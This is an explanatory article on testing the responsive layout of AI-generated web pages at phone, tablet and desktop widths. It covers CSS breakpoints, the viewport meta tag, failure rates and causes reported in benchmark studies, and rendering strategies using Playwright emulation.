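# Judging the responsive layout of generated web pages at phone, tablet and desktop widths

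## How one page takes different shapes at different widths

Responsive layout is a way of building a web page so that its contents rearrange to fit the available width. The same file serves phones, tablets and desktop computers, with text and pictures in a single narrow column on a phone and side by side on a desktop. The layout depends on the width of the viewport, the area in which a browser lays out and shows a page. The viewport takes up nearly the whole screen on a phone, while on a desktop it is the inside of the browser window, which the user can resize.

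AI models now write whole web pages from a written request or a picture of a design, but many people who compare these models look only at a desktop screenshot of each page. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does It Render Everywhere?* that the usual benchmarks for turning screenshots into code compare each page with its original under one fixed rendering. They show a generated page that looks fine on a desktop but spills over the edge of a phone screen. A phone screenshot is easy to add to the test but harder to judge, because a good page should look different on a phone than on a desktop.

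### From fixed widths to responsive layout

Early web designers built each page for one fixed width. The usual width went from 640 pixels to 800 and then to 1,024 as monitors grew, according to web.dev's *Introduction*, a chapter of Google's course on responsive design. Such a page leaves empty space in a wider window and causes horizontal overflow in a narrower one, where content extends past the side of the viewport and the reader has to scroll sideways or miss it. Other designers set column widths in percentages, so that the layout stretched and shrank with the window. These fluid layouts worked in a wider range of windows but looked squashed in very narrow ones and stretched in very wide ones.

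In 2010 the designer Ethan Marcotte proposed combining fluid columns with flexible images and style rules that switch on or off with the width of the viewport. He named the approach in his *A List Apart* article "Responsive Web Design". On his demonstration page, a set of images runs three to a row by default, two below 400 pixels, and six from 1,300 pixels up. Marcotte argued that designers should stop building a separate site for each new device and treat the versions as "facets of the same experience".

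### A small page at three widths

Consider a page with a navigation bar (the site's name and five links), three cards in a row, each a box with a heading and a few lines of text, and one large photograph, 1,200 pixels wide and 600 high. A few lines of CSS, the language in which authors write a page's style rules, are enough to make it responsive:

```css
body   { max-width: 1200px; margin: 0 auto; padding: 0 16px; }
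nav    { display: flex; flex-wrap: wrap; gap: 24px; }
img    { max-width: 100%; height: auto; }
.cards { display: grid; gap: 24px; grid-template-columns: 1fr; }

@media (width >= 600px)  { .cards { grid-template-columns: 1fr 1fr; } }
@media (width >= 1000px) { .cards { grid-template-columns: 1fr 1fr 1fr; } }
```

Some of these sizes are fixed, such as the 24-pixel gap between cards. Others are fluid. `1fr` means one equal share of the space left, and `max-width: 100%` lets the photograph shrink with its surroundings but never grow past its natural size. The two lines that begin with `@media` contain media queries, which are true-or-false conditions about the device or browser that shows the page. *Media Queries Level 4* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines `(width >= 600px)` as true when the viewport is 600 pixels wide or more. A breakpoint is a width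 at which the style rules switch from one layout to another. This page has two, at 600 and 1,000 pixels.

If the name and links need about 560 pixels side by side, the page comes out as follows.

| Viewport width | Navigation bar | Cards | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 (phone) | wraps onto a second line | one column, each card 358 wide | 358 × 179 |
| 768 (tablet) | one line | two in a row, the third below, each 356 wide | 736 × 368 |
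| 1,440 (desktop) | one line | three in a row, each 384 wide | 1,200 × 600 |

Reflow is the rearrangement of content when the width changes. Here, the number of cards that fit in a row changes, but their size stays almost the same.

Suppose the author had left out both media queries and given the cards three fixed columns of 384 pixels. At 1,440 pixels wide, the result is pixel-identical. At 768, the second card extends 40 pixels past the right edge of the viewport and the third is entirely outside it. At 390, even the first card runs 10 pixels over the edge. This is a desktop-only page, meaning that it works at desktop width but fails on a phone or tablet. A judge who sees only the desktop screenshot can't tell it from the responsive version.

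### CSS pixels and the viewport meta tag

All these widths are in CSS pixels, which are different from the physical dots of the screen. W3C's *em, px, pt, cm, in*, a guide to CSS units, explains that the length of a pixel depends on the type of device and how far from the eye people hold it, so that a line one pixel thick looks much the same everywhere. Pixel density is the number of physical dots to each CSS pixel, counted along one side. An iPhone 13 has 1,170 dots across its screen and a density of 3, so its viewport is 390 CSS pixels wide. Screenshots can confuse testers because a full-resolution one from that phone is 1,170 image pixels wide, not much narrower than one from a 1,440-pixel desktop window at density 1. It still shows the phone layout, because media queries use the viewport width of 390 CSS pixels.

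Viewport widths can also be fractional. Many developers write a breakpoint as two conditions, one for widths up to 600 pixels and one for widths from 601, and web.dev's *Responsive web design basics*, a guide from the same Google site, recommends this. The W3C draft warns that zooming or an uneven pixel density can produce a viewport of, say, 600.5 pixels, where neither condition is true and neither set of styles applies. The `>=` form in the example avoids the gap.

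There is one more line that the page needs, in its HTML:

```html
<meta name="viewport" content="width=device-width, initial-scale=1">
```

The viewport meta tag exists because nearly every web page was designed for a desktop window when phones first got full browsers. Phone browsers therefore lay a page out as if the viewport were much wider than it is, then scale the page down to fit. W3C's *CSS Viewport Module Level 1* (2024) gives the typical layout width as 980 to 1,024 pixels. In the tag, `width=device-width` sets the layout width to the device's own width, and `initial-scale=1` sets the scale to one to one.

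Without the tag, a phone that defaults to 980 pixels lays out the example page at that width. The 600-pixel condition is true and the 1,000-pixel condition is false, so the phone produces the tablet layout and shrinks it to 390/980, or about 40 per cent. Text set at 16 pixels appears at a little over 6. Some browsers enlarge the text to compensate, which can make font sizes inconsistent, according to web.dev. On a phone that defaults to 1,024 pixels, the same page would show three columns, smaller still. A desktop browser ignores the tag when its window is narrowed to 390 pixels, so a tester who checks pages that way will not notice that the tag is missing.

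### Why the phone picture should differ from the desktop picture

Software testers often look for faults by comparing two screenshots of the same thing and flagging the differences. Comparing the example page at 390 and 1,440 pixels this way would flag nearly everything, even though all the changes are intentional. The comparison can also favour the wrong page, because a page that shrinks its desktop layout to fit the phone, making the text unreadable, looks far more like the desktop screenshot than a page that reflows properly.

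Guo and colleagues had to deal with this when they labelled generated pages as compatible or incompatible across devices and browsers. They count as a failure only what a user can see, what makes the page worse to look at or use, and what does not come from "intended responsive adaptation". In practice their annotators followed two different rules. For two browsers on the same device, any difference in an element's position, size or appearance is a fault. For two different devices, the layout may reflow freely, and the page fails only if an element goes missing, runs past the viewport or overlaps another. If the layout does not reflow at all, the page fails when the scaled-down version is distorted. (The annotators must have read "distorted" generously, since the authors' list of failures includes pages that merely shrink until the text is too small to read.)

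The rule about missing elements is the least reliable part. Marcotte listed selectively showing and hiding elements as a good use of media queries. The web.dev guide advises against hiding content for lack of room, because screen size does not predict what a reader wants. Its example is a weather page that drops the pollen count on phones, even though readers with hay fever need it. Phone pages also commonly put their links in a menu that opens with a button, so the links are missing from the screenshot even though they are on the page. Guo and colleagues kept their labels clean by removing pages that depended on collapsible menus, but a tester who has to score whatever a model produces cannot do the same.

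### Judging with and without a reference design

How much a judge has to decide about intention depends on what the model was given. In reference-based judging, the judge has a picture of the correct result. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three images of one page, as it should look on desktop, tablet and phone, and asks it to write a single page that reproduces all three. The benchmark has 100 such tasks. A VLM judge, a vision-language model that scores pages from screenshots, then compares each rendering with the design for the same device. It divides the page into blocks and scores each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, where 1 means no visible difference and 0.75 allows a misalignment of less than two pixels. Because the judge never compares the phone rendering with the desktop one, it doesn't have to decide which differences between them are intended.

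In reference-free judging, the page is requested in words, with no picture of the intended design, and many layouts would be acceptable. *OpenSkillEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has a judge score phone or tablet screenshots from 1 to 5, given a description of the device. The judge applies general criteria: no horizontal overflow, navigation within reach, touch targets of at least 44 pixels, text readable without zooming, and content that adapts to the width. A clean reflow with a properly adapted menu earns a 5, and a page that appears at desktop width and needs zooming and scrolling earns a 1.

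The same page can score quite differently under reference-based and reference-free judging. Suppose a designer's tablet picture shows the three cards side by side, while the example page puts two in a row and the third below. The page's layout works well, but a reference-based judge will mark it down because it measures fidelity to the design and only indirectly usability. A reference-free judge can instead overlook a fault. If the third card vanished at phone width, a judge given only the phone screenshot could not tell that a card was missing.

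In many tasks, the model receives a single picture, usually of the desktop, so the judge has a reference design at 1,440 pixels but not at 390. *Figma2Code* (2026), a benchmark that starts from design files, therefore scores layout responsiveness separately from visual fidelity to the supplied design. Guo and colleagues compare the phone layout against the page's own desktop rendering, which shows the judge what content to expect but not how it should be arranged.

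### What a tester has to settle

Whatever the task, the tester must decide which widths to check, who or what will judge the page at each width, and how to combine those judgments into one score.

Walsh (2018), in *Automatic Identification of Presentation Failures in Responsive Web Pages*, considers it infeasible to check a layout thoroughly on all devices because there are too many widths. Besides collisions, protrusions and bad wrapping, Walsh catalogues failures that occur only across a small range of widths, which a sample can miss. On the example page, widths of 390, 768 and 1,440 pixels cover each of the three layouts once, but the cards are narrowest at 600 pixels, where the two-column layout begins. Each card is 272 pixels wide there, compared with 358 on the phone, so a button that fits at all three sampled widths may stick out. Knowing where breakpoints usually fall does not solve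 this if page authors follow the web.dev guide and place them where the content needs them rather than at the sizes of known devices.

The judge may be a program that measures the page in the browser, a vision-language model, or a person. Where judges report failures, testers need a way to say how good the reports are, and the customary figures are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of reported failures that are real. Recall is the share of real failures that the judge reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

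F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guo and colleagues tested their detector, which reads both screenshots and the DOM (the browser's tree of page elements, with their positions and sizes), on 408 pairs of renderings, each pair showing one page in two environments. It raised 8 false alarms and missed 11 real failures, and their published rates imply that it correctly reported 88. Precision is therefore 88 out of 96, or 0.917; recall is 88 out of 99, or 0.889; and F1 is 0.903. Accuracy, the share of all pairs labelled correctly, is 0.953, but it overstates how well a detector works when most pairs are sound. A program that never reported anything would still label 309 of the 408 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 0.757, but its recall would be zero.

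The simplest way to produce a single score is to take an average. He and colleagues average over all their design images, and *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026), a later study that uses their evaluator, also gives the score for each device. The choice of scoring method matters most for a page like the fixed-column version of the example, which is faultless at 1,440 pixels and broken at 768 and 390. Averaging the scores at the three widths gives it partial credit, while taking the lowest of the three gives it almost none. Single-width scoring, which evaluates a page from renderings at only one viewport width, gives it full marks if that width is the desktop width.

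## What goes wrong in generated pages, and how often

Researchers first catalogued layout failures in human-written pages. *Automated Layout Failure Detection for Responsive Web Pages Without an Explicit Oracle* (Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2017) describes five types of failure that appear at some viewport widths but not others. Walsh's 2018 thesis traces examples of each type to the CSS that causes them. Some of these failures are also common in generated pages, but the most common one there is not among the five.

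### Five failures from human-written pages

In an element collision, two elements that stand side by side on a wide screen overlap on a narrow one. Suppose the example page uses absolute positioning to fix the five links to the right-hand end of the navigation bar, so the browser reserves no space for them. At 1,440 pixels the links and the site's name are at opposite ends of the bar, but at 500 pixels the links cover part of the name. On a live site called MidwayMeetup, two forms overlapped and one covered the other's submit button, so visitors with narrow screens could not use the page for its main purpose.

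An element protrusion is content that no longer fits inside its container. For example, a navigation bar with a fixed height of 40 pixels has room for one line of links. On a phone the links wrap onto a second line, and two 24-pixel lines with a 24-pixel gap between them need 72 pixels, so the second line hangs below the bar and overlaps whatever comes next. A similar problem on the PDFescape website was harder to notice. Its header had the rule `overflow: hidden`, which cuts off anything that sticks out, so the navigation links disappeared at a few widths just above 800 pixels.

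Viewport protrusion is another name for horizontal overflow. Without the `img` rule, the photograph on the example page stays 1,200 pixels wide on every device. On the phone, it starts 16 pixels from the left edge and ends 826 pixels beyond the right edge.

A wrapping failure occurs when an item drops from a row onto a new line against the author's intent. This type of failure is the hardest to tell from intended layout. Just below 592 pixels, the last link on the example page no longer fits beside the others and moves to a second line by itself. Walsh counted a link that did this on Airbnb's site as a failure, while conceding that the problem was purely aesthetic. The third card on the example page also drops to a second row at tablet width, but the author intended it to.

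The last type, the small-range failure, exists at only a few widths, often because two media queries overlap. Suppose the author pins the navigation bar to the top of the screen on phones, and adds space at the top of the page so that the bar does not cover anything:

```css
@media (max-width: 600px) {
  nav  { position: fixed; top: 0; }
  body { padding-top: 72px; }
}
@media (min-width: 600px) {
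  body { padding-top: 0; }
}
```

At 599 pixels only the phone rules apply, and at 601 only the others. At exactly 600 both sets apply, so the browser pins the bar but removes the space, and the bar covers the top of the first cards. Cloudconvert, a file-conversion site, had the same kind of fault only at 980 pixels.

Walsh and colleagues searched for these failures on 26 live pages, 25 of which came from a service that suggests useful websites at random. They found 33 distinct failures on 16 of the pages. Walsh later repaired them and found that some shared a cause, which reduced the count to 27: ten wrapping failures, seven viewport protrusions, six element collisions, three element protrusions and one small-range failure. Two of the collisions also occurred at only one or two widths, so the small-range count is somewhat low. Fourteen of the 27 repairs took only one or two changes to the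 code. In a further sample of ten pages, seven had failures.

Walsh kept only pages whose layout visibly adapted as the window narrowed, then examined them in a desktop browser at widths from 320 to 1,400 pixels. The five types therefore leave out pages that never adapt and the effects of a missing viewport meta tag, which do not show in a desktop browser.

### How often generated pages fail

Guo and colleagues measured the failure rate of generated pages with a dataset they call WebCompat. They took 60 existing web pages, half from a collection of real websites and half from Design2Code-Hard, a set of difficult pages with long content, intricate HTML or non-English text. They gave screenshots of these pages to eight generators and asked for code to reproduce them. Three of the generators were GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly. Two were commercial tools, the page builder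 v0 and the AI code editor Cursor. The other three were versions of DCGen, an academic system that divides a screenshot into parts and writes code for each part, each version running on one of those three models.

This produced 480 pages. Guo and colleagues discarded pages that were blank, malformed, impossible to render or dependent on collapsible menus, and kept 254. They opened each one in nine environments through BrowserStack, a service that runs real devices and browsers. Three were phone browsers (Chrome on a Pixel 7, and Safari and Chrome on an iPhone 13), and six were desktop browsers on Windows and macOS with a viewport 1,280 pixels wide. Annotators compared the desktop Chrome rendering on Windows with each of the other eight, for a total of 2,032 pairs. A page fails if any of its eight pairs fails. The researchers set aside 51 pages to test their detector and analysed the remaining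 203.

Of those 203 pages, 139 (68 per cent) failed somewhere. On 137 of them the only failures were between desktop and phone, and on the other 2 they were between desktop browsers. For a tester who can add only one more rendering, another width is therefore a better choice than another browser.

The average hides large differences between generators:

| Generator | Pages analysed | Pages that failed | Failure rate |
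|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 10 | 43% |
| DCGen with Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Cursor | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| DCGen with GPT-4 | 25 | 21 | 84% |
| DCGen with GPT-5.1 | 28 | 26 | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43 | 43 | 100% |

GPT-5.1, prompted directly, supplied more than a fifth of the pages and failed on every one. Without it, the overall failure rate falls to 96 out of 160, or 60 per cent. The samples for the other generators are small. v0, for example, failed on 5 of 19 pages, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 12 to 49 per cent. The table therefore supports the claim that v0 does better than GPT-5.1, but not that it does better than Gemini 3 Flash.

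GPT-5.1 was no safer than the older GPT-4, which failed on fewer than half of its pages with the same prompt. Because the newer model did no better, and all three models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, it is hard to guess how the models of late 2026 would do. A tester who wants a failure rate for a current model will have to measure it.

### Do people do better?

For comparison, Guo and colleagues rendered and labelled 60 human-written pages in the same way. The pages came from Design2Code and its harder version, and predate the recent wave of AI-written pages. Twenty-four of them (40 per cent) failed. As with the generated pages, nearly all the failures were between devices.

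The two groups of pages do not match exactly. About half of the generated pages copy websites from the DCGen collection, which the researchers left out of the human group because many of those sites rely on JavaScript. Generated copies of the Design2Code-Hard pages, which are closer in origin to the human group, failed more often (74 of 95, or 78 per cent) than copies of the DCGen sites (65 of 108, or 60 per cent). So the mismatch does not seem to explain the gap between the generated pages' failure rate of 68 per cent and the human pages' 40 per cent, and may even make it look smaller. Guo and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant (p < 0.001, Fisher's exact test). This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the test treats the 203 generated pages as independent when many are copies of the same design by different generators. Still, the gap is 20 percentage points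 even without GPT-5.1's pages.

The 68 per cent should not be compared with rates from studies that tested different widths or defined failure differently. Walsh and colleagues found failures on 16 of their 26 human-written pages, or 62 per cent, but this does not show that people do almost as badly as the generators. Walsh and colleagues searched the whole range of widths and counted unintended wrapping as a failure, while Guo and colleagues looked at two phone models and one desktop viewport and allowed content to reflow freely.

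### What the 68 per cent leaves out

WebCompat includes no tablets, so it doesn't cover the wide range between its phones and its 1,280-pixel desktop viewport, including the widths where the example page shows two columns. A page whose only fault appears at 768 pixels counts as sound in this study. Because a page fails if any rendering fails, adding widths could raise the failure rate but not lower it.

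The pages are also simpler than many that people ask for, since each is a single static file whose content doesn't change in response to the user. Excluding pages with collapsible menus could have raised or lowered the rate. Such a menu often indicates a proper phone layout, so the filter may have discarded some of the best pages, but it also discarded every page whose menu would not open on a phone or opened over the content. *OpenSkillEval* covers both menus and tablets, but it does not count failures.

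The 68 per cent figure also depends on the prompt. The generators received a picture of a page and a request to reproduce it, with no mention of other devices. Guo and colleagues kept the prompt neutral on purpose, and they acknowledge that asking for compatibility could improve the results. The figure therefore describes what these generators do when nobody asks for a responsive page. This is realistic, since many users will not think to ask, but it does not show that the models are unable to write responsive pages.

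### What the failures look like

The annotators also recorded what was wrong with each failing pair. A pair can have several symptoms, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What the user sees | Share of failing pairs | Closest type in human-written pages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole page shrinks to fit the screen, and the text is too small to read | 42.1% | none |
| The page opens at the wrong scale, so that the side is cut off or part of the screen stays empty | 23.1% | none |
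| Content runs out of its container or the viewport | 23.1% | element or viewport protrusion |
| A large blank area appears at the bottom | 13.8% | none |
| An image is stretched | 10.8% | none |
| Elements overlap | 5.5% | element collision |
| An element is missing | 2.1% | none |
| Colours or other styling change | 0.5% | none |

Guo and colleagues class the shrinking, scale, blank-area, overflow and overlap problems as page-level failures, and 88.3 per cent of failing pairs had at least one. Only 13.4 per cent had a failure confined to a single element, such as a stretched image. These are shares of pairs rather than pages, so a page that breaks in all three phone environments counts three times.

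Wrapping, the most frequent failure in Walsh's repairs, has no row in the table because the annotators accepted it as normal reflow. The most frequent failure in generated pages is that the layout doesn't adapt at all, and the phone shows a miniature of the desktop page. Every element is present, nothing overlaps and nothing sticks out of its container. A tester whose checklist covers only the five failures from human-written pages could therefore pass such a page, even though nobody can read it without zooming in.

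A checklist for generated pages also needs some faults that WebCompat does not count separately. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI web coding, lists 11 types of defect, drawn from more than 200 submissions to v0's user community and related bug reports on GitHub. Seven of them are visual. Besides overflow, overlapping text, distorted sizes and elements that hide one another, they include crowding, misalignment and text that is too close in colour to its background. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes a manual inspection of some of the worst-scoring interfaces that language models had generated. Layout defects were frequent, including labels out of line with their checkboxes and list items that filled only half the width of their container.

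Neither study reports how often these defects occur at each screen width, so the studies are useful for deciding what to look for, but not for estimating how many phone layouts fail.

### The code behind the failures

Guo and colleagues checked the HTML and CSS of each of the 139 failing pages for the cause. The most common cause was a missing or misused viewport meta tag, on 64 pages (46.0 per cent). This problem accounts for the shrunken pages and many of those at the wrong scale.

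Nearly half of the failing pages lack the tag, which is one line of HTML, but some of them have other faults as well. Even if adding the tag fixed all 64, 75 of the 203 pages, or 37 per cent, would still be broken. The true figure is probably higher, because a page without the tag never has to fit into 390 pixels, so any fixed widths in its layout may do no visible harm until someone adds the tag.

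The next three causes are mistakes in the CSS. Each of these lines puts one of them into the example page:

```css
nav    { display: flex; gap: 24px; }
.cards { width: 100%; min-width: 1100px; }
img    { width: 100%; height: 600px; }
```

The `nav` rule no longer has `flex-wrap: wrap`. A flex container keeps its items on one line by default, so the name and links still need 560 pixels on the phone. If none of the labels can break across lines, the row runs 186 pixels past the right edge. Missing wrapping rules affected 41 pages (29.5 per cent). The same mistake in a grid is to set three equal columns at every width. The cards on the phone would then be about 103 pixels wide, which may not cause overflow but leaves room for only a word or two on each line.

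In the second rule, the `min-width` overrides the seemingly responsive `width: 100%` on any narrow screen, so the cards end 726 pixels beyond the edge of the phone. Fixed dimensions like this affected 27 pages (19.4 per cent). They are also common in human-written pages. Walsh found a minimum width of 1,100 pixels on a row of flags on the language-learning site Duolingo, and fixed eight of the 27 failures by replacing fixed sizes with fluid ones. Walsh also found media queries that clashed or switched to the desktop layout too early. Clashing queries do not appear among the causes in WebCompat, but a study that samples so few widths would rarely detect one.

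The `img` rule lets the photograph's width shrink while its height stays the same. On the phone, the picture measures 358 by 600 pixels instead of 358 by 179, so everything in it looks more than three times as tall as it should. Fixed image sizes affected 14 pages (10.1 per cent). On 3 more pages, style rules hid an element on small screens, and users had no other way to reach it. The default styles of particular browsers caused trouble on 2 pages.

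These shares depend heavily on one generator. All 43 of GPT-5.1's pages failed, and they make up 31 per cent of all failures. Failure across so many different designs suggests one repeated mistake, such as leaving out the viewport tag. This is a guess, because Guo and colleagues do not give the causes for each generator. If it is right, a missing tag would account for a much smaller share of failures in a model that doesn't repeat this mistake, and missing wrapping rules could be the main cause.

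They also searched the code for features associated with responsive layout and found at least one in 97.5 per cent of instances. The keyword `flex` appeared in 95.1 per cent and `grid` in 43.3 per cent. They conclude that the models have learned about responsive features but use them incompletely. The search is weak evidence that the models have learned about these features, because `flex` and `grid` are ordinary ways to arrange things in rows and columns, which developers also use on desktop-only pages. The search would also count the faulty `nav` rule above as a responsive feature.

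More careful measurements of the code have the same problem. *Figma2Code* assesses responsiveness by the share of layout sizes in relative units, such as percentages, and by how much of the page uses absolute or fixed positioning. A high share of relative units is a good sign, and a page full of fixed widths would score badly. But the viewport meta tag is in the HTML and affects neither number, so the example page gets the same result with or without it.

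## Choosing the widths and rendering the page

The code alone does not show what people will see, so a tester has to render the page. For each page, the tester should:

1. choose the viewport widths;
2. decide whether to produce each width by resizing a desktop browser, by device emulation (making a desktop browser behave like a named phone or tablet), or on a real device;
3. load the page and wait until it stops changing;
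4. capture a screenshot and the DOM, once with any menu closed and once with it open.

### Why three widths can miss a fault

Taking one screenshot each at phone, tablet and desktop widths, such as 390, 768 and 1,440 pixels, can miss layout failures at the widths in between. Suppose the example page instead had a navigation bar that spans the whole viewport, never wraps, and needs 900 pixels for its links. A media query swaps the links for a menu button at 800 pixels and below. The phone and tablet screenshots show the button, and the desktop screenshot shows the full bar with enough room. From 801 to 899 pixels, the page shows the full bar without enough room, and the last link runs off the side.

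Real devices fall in that range. A seventh-generation iPad, held upright, is 810 CSS pixels wide, so the bar would run 90 pixels past the edge of its screen. A tester who had chosen 810 as the tablet width would have found the fault, but only by luck. If the bar needed 800 pixels and collapsed at 760, the fault would appear at 768 but not at 810.

### Fixed widths, breakpoints and sweeps

Between two breakpoints, a page keeps the same style rules while its room shrinks. Content that lacks room therefore sticks out furthest at the narrow end, just before the next set of rules takes over. For the long navigation bar this is at 801 pixels, where it runs 99 pixels over. The most useful widths to test are the ones on either side of each breakpoint, and a tester can find the breakpoints by running this JavaScript in the loaded page:

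```js
[...document.styleSheets]
  .flatMap(sheet => [...sheet.cssRules])
  .filter(rule => rule instanceof CSSMediaRule)
  .map(rule => rule.conditionText);
```

The result is a list of conditions such as `(max-width: 800px)`. Some authors write widths in `em` units, and 48em is 768 pixels at the usual default text size. The code stops with an error if the page uses a stylesheet from another site that blocks scripts from reading it. It also misses layout changes made by the page's JavaScript and media queries nested inside other rules.

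It is easy to miss a layout change by one pixel, because `max-width: 800px` changes the layout between 800 and 801 pixels, while `min-width: 800px` changes it between 799 and 800. Testing at 799, 800 and 801 pixels covers both forms and also catches two rules that clash at exactly 800.

Some faults occur far from any breakpoint. With its original navigation bar, the example page drops its last link onto a second line at widths just below 592 pixels, but no media query uses that width. The only reliable way to find such a fault is a sweep, which tests the page at many widths across a range.

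The table compares how long these plans take for the example page with the long navigation bar, which has breakpoints at 600, 800 and 1,000 pixels. The times are calculated at two seconds per render.

| Plan | Renders per page | Time for 100 such pages | Fault from 801 to 899 | Fault at a single width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390, 768 and 1,440 | 3 | 10 minutes | missed | missed unless it is at one of the three |
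| Three widths around each breakpoint, plus 390 and 1,440 | 11 | 37 minutes | found at 801 | found if it is at a breakpoint |
| Every 40 pixels from 320 to 1,440 | 29 | 97 minutes | found at 840 and 880 | one chance in 40 |
| Every pixel from 320 to 1,440 | 1,121 | 62 hours | found | found |

A sweep in steps of 40 pixels is certain to find any fault within its range that lasts for at least 40 consecutive widths. It would miss the fault that Walsh found on Cloudconvert at 980 pixels, because it goes from 960 to 1,000.

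A full sweep is practical only when a program does the judging. The language models that Guo and colleagues tried as judges cost 9 to 14 cents per comparison. Using one to compare every width with the desktop rendering would cost more than $100 per page, against about a dollar for the 11-width plan. A sensible compromise is to let a program measure element positions at every width, much as Walsh and colleagues did, and to take screenshots only at common device widths, around breakpoints, and wherever the program finds something suspicious.

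### Resizing a desktop browser is not the same as emulating a phone

Playwright, a Microsoft tool that lets a program control a browser, can produce a 390-pixel viewport in two ways:

```js
// A desktop browser with a narrow viewport
const resized = await browser.newContext({
  viewport: { width: 390, height: 844 }
});

// A desktop browser that behaves like a phone
const phone = await browser.newContext({ ...devices['iPhone 13'] });
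```

The important difference is that the iPhone profile turns on `isMobile`. According to Playwright's *Browser* reference page, this setting makes the browser apply the viewport meta tag and accept touch events. The setting is off by default, so the first version ignores the tag.

The setting does not work in Firefox, so a tester has to emulate phones in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, or in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Playwright's *Release notes* for versions 1.55 to 1.65 list no change to this.

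Here is the original example page in each set-up:

| Set-up | Layout width | Cards per row | Scale | Size of 16-pixel text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag, desktop browser resized to 390 | 390 | 1 | 100% | 16 |
| No tag, phone emulation | 980 | 2 | 40% | 6.4 |
| With tag, phone emulation | 390 | 1 | 100% | 16 |

In the second row, a 44-pixel-high button shrinks to 17.5 pixels, which is hard to hit with a finger. The first and third rows are identical, so resizing alone would not reveal the most common cause of failure in WebCompat.

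The 980-pixel width is a convention among browser makers. QuirksMode's *Meta viewport* reports older tests in which six of eight mobile browsers laid out pages at 980 pixels and the other two at 1,024. Playwright also uses 980. One of Microsoft's automated tests for Playwright opens an empty page without the viewport meta tag in a 320-pixel viewport with `isMobile` on, and checks that the page reports a width of 980. Another opens a page with the tag and checks that the width is 320.

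A tester can run the same check on every generated page. Microsoft's tests read `window.innerWidth`, but on a phone, overflowing content can increase that number. `document.documentElement.clientWidth` is safer because it gives the width the browser used for the layout.

The problem looks much milder on a tablet. An 810-pixel-wide iPad shrinks a 980-pixel layout only to 83 per cent, so the text appears at 13.2 pixels, which most people can read. A tablet screenshot therefore can't replace a phone screenshot here.

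Resizing is still useful because a missing viewport tag can hide other faults. Suppose the page lacks both the tag and the `flex-wrap` rule, so that its original navigation bar needs 560 pixels on one line. In phone emulation, the bar fits into the 980-pixel layout, and a check for horizontal overflow detects none. In a desktop browser at 390 pixels, the bar runs 186 pixels past the edge. The score should be based on the emulated rendering, since that is what people get today, but resizing shows what they would get if someone only added the tag.

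A sweep of a page without the viewport meta tag also needs plain resizing. In phone emulation, such a page keeps its 980-pixel layout however narrow the device is, so the sweep would test the same layout hundreds of times.

### What else emulation changes

A phone profile also sets the pixel density, the screen size and the user agent, which is the text a browser sends to identify itself. Playwright's *Emulation*, a guide to these profiles, warns that any custom viewport has to come after the profile in the code. Otherwise the profile replaces it, and the tester may think a page passed at a width the browser never used.

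Emulating a phone also changes the results of media queries about input. In Microsoft's tests, an emulated iPhone 6 matches the queries for no hover and a coarse pointer, meaning a finger, while a desktop page gives the opposite results. If a page shows its submenus only on mouse hover, they can be opened in a resized desktop browser but may not open on a phone.

Phone emulation also changes how scrollbars are drawn. According to the Mozilla engineer Sasha in *Clarify behavior of "isMobile" argument of "browsingContext.setViewport" command on the spec level*, Chrome's own command for phone emulation applies the viewport meta tag, resets the zoom, adjusts text sizes and draws scrollbars on top of the page. A desktop scrollbar usually sits beside the page and can take up 15 pixels, which leaves 375 pixels for the layout in a 390-pixel window. Each card on the example page is then 343 pixels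 wide instead of 358, even though the media queries still use 390.

Sasha believes that Playwright's `isMobile` needs only the tag and scrollbar parts of this list, plus touch input. Text adjustment is the part most likely to make a page look different in an emulator than on a phone. If a phone browser enlarges some of the text on a page without the tag, that text will be larger than 6.4 pixels and may no longer fit its box.

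### When to use real devices

Emulating a phone leaves the browser's layout engine unchanged. An example in Playwright's guide applies the iPhone 13 profile to Chromium, which gives the page an iPhone's width and pixel density but still uses Chromium to lay it out. In *How to emulate mobile devices with Playwright*, the website-monitoring company Checkly recommends emulation for checking several viewport sizes, but warns that combining a device profile with a different browser can mislead if a page depends on features of the device's own browser. Running the iPhone profile in WebKit is closer to Safari, but still leaves out the phone's toolbars and on-screen keyboard.

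Guo and colleagues used real phones, but their results suggest that most testers do not need to check every page on one, since hardly any pages failed only between desktop browsers. This evidence is indirect, because desktop browsers may agree with one another more closely than an emulated phone agrees with a real one. Emulating every page and checking a sample on real phones would show how often emulated and real phones disagree.

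### Loading the page and letting it settle

It is best to open a generated page through a local web server, because browsers restrict what a page loaded from disk can do. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this for the mobile test in *WebCoderBench*, a benchmark of web applications written by language models. They start measuring at DOMContentLoaded, when the browser has finished reading the HTML, and add a step to synchronise with rendering.

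Images and fonts may still be loading at DOMContentLoaded. If the example page lacked the `img` rule, the photograph would take up almost no room until its file arrived, and then extend 826 pixels past the edge of the phone. A measurement taken before the file arrived would find no overflow. The tester should wait for all visible images and for `document.fonts.ready`, a signal that the page's fonts have loaded.

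Fonts can change the result even on a page with no fault. The original navigation bar needs 560 pixels, of which 120 are gaps and 440 are text. If the intended font is missing and the substitute is 5 per cent wider, the text needs 462 pixels and the bar needs 582. With the padding on either side, the bar then wraps below 614 pixels instead of 592. At a test width of 600 pixels, the links fit on one line if the computer has the intended font and wrap if it doesn't. Test servers often have few fonts, so the tester should install the common ones and use the same set for every page.

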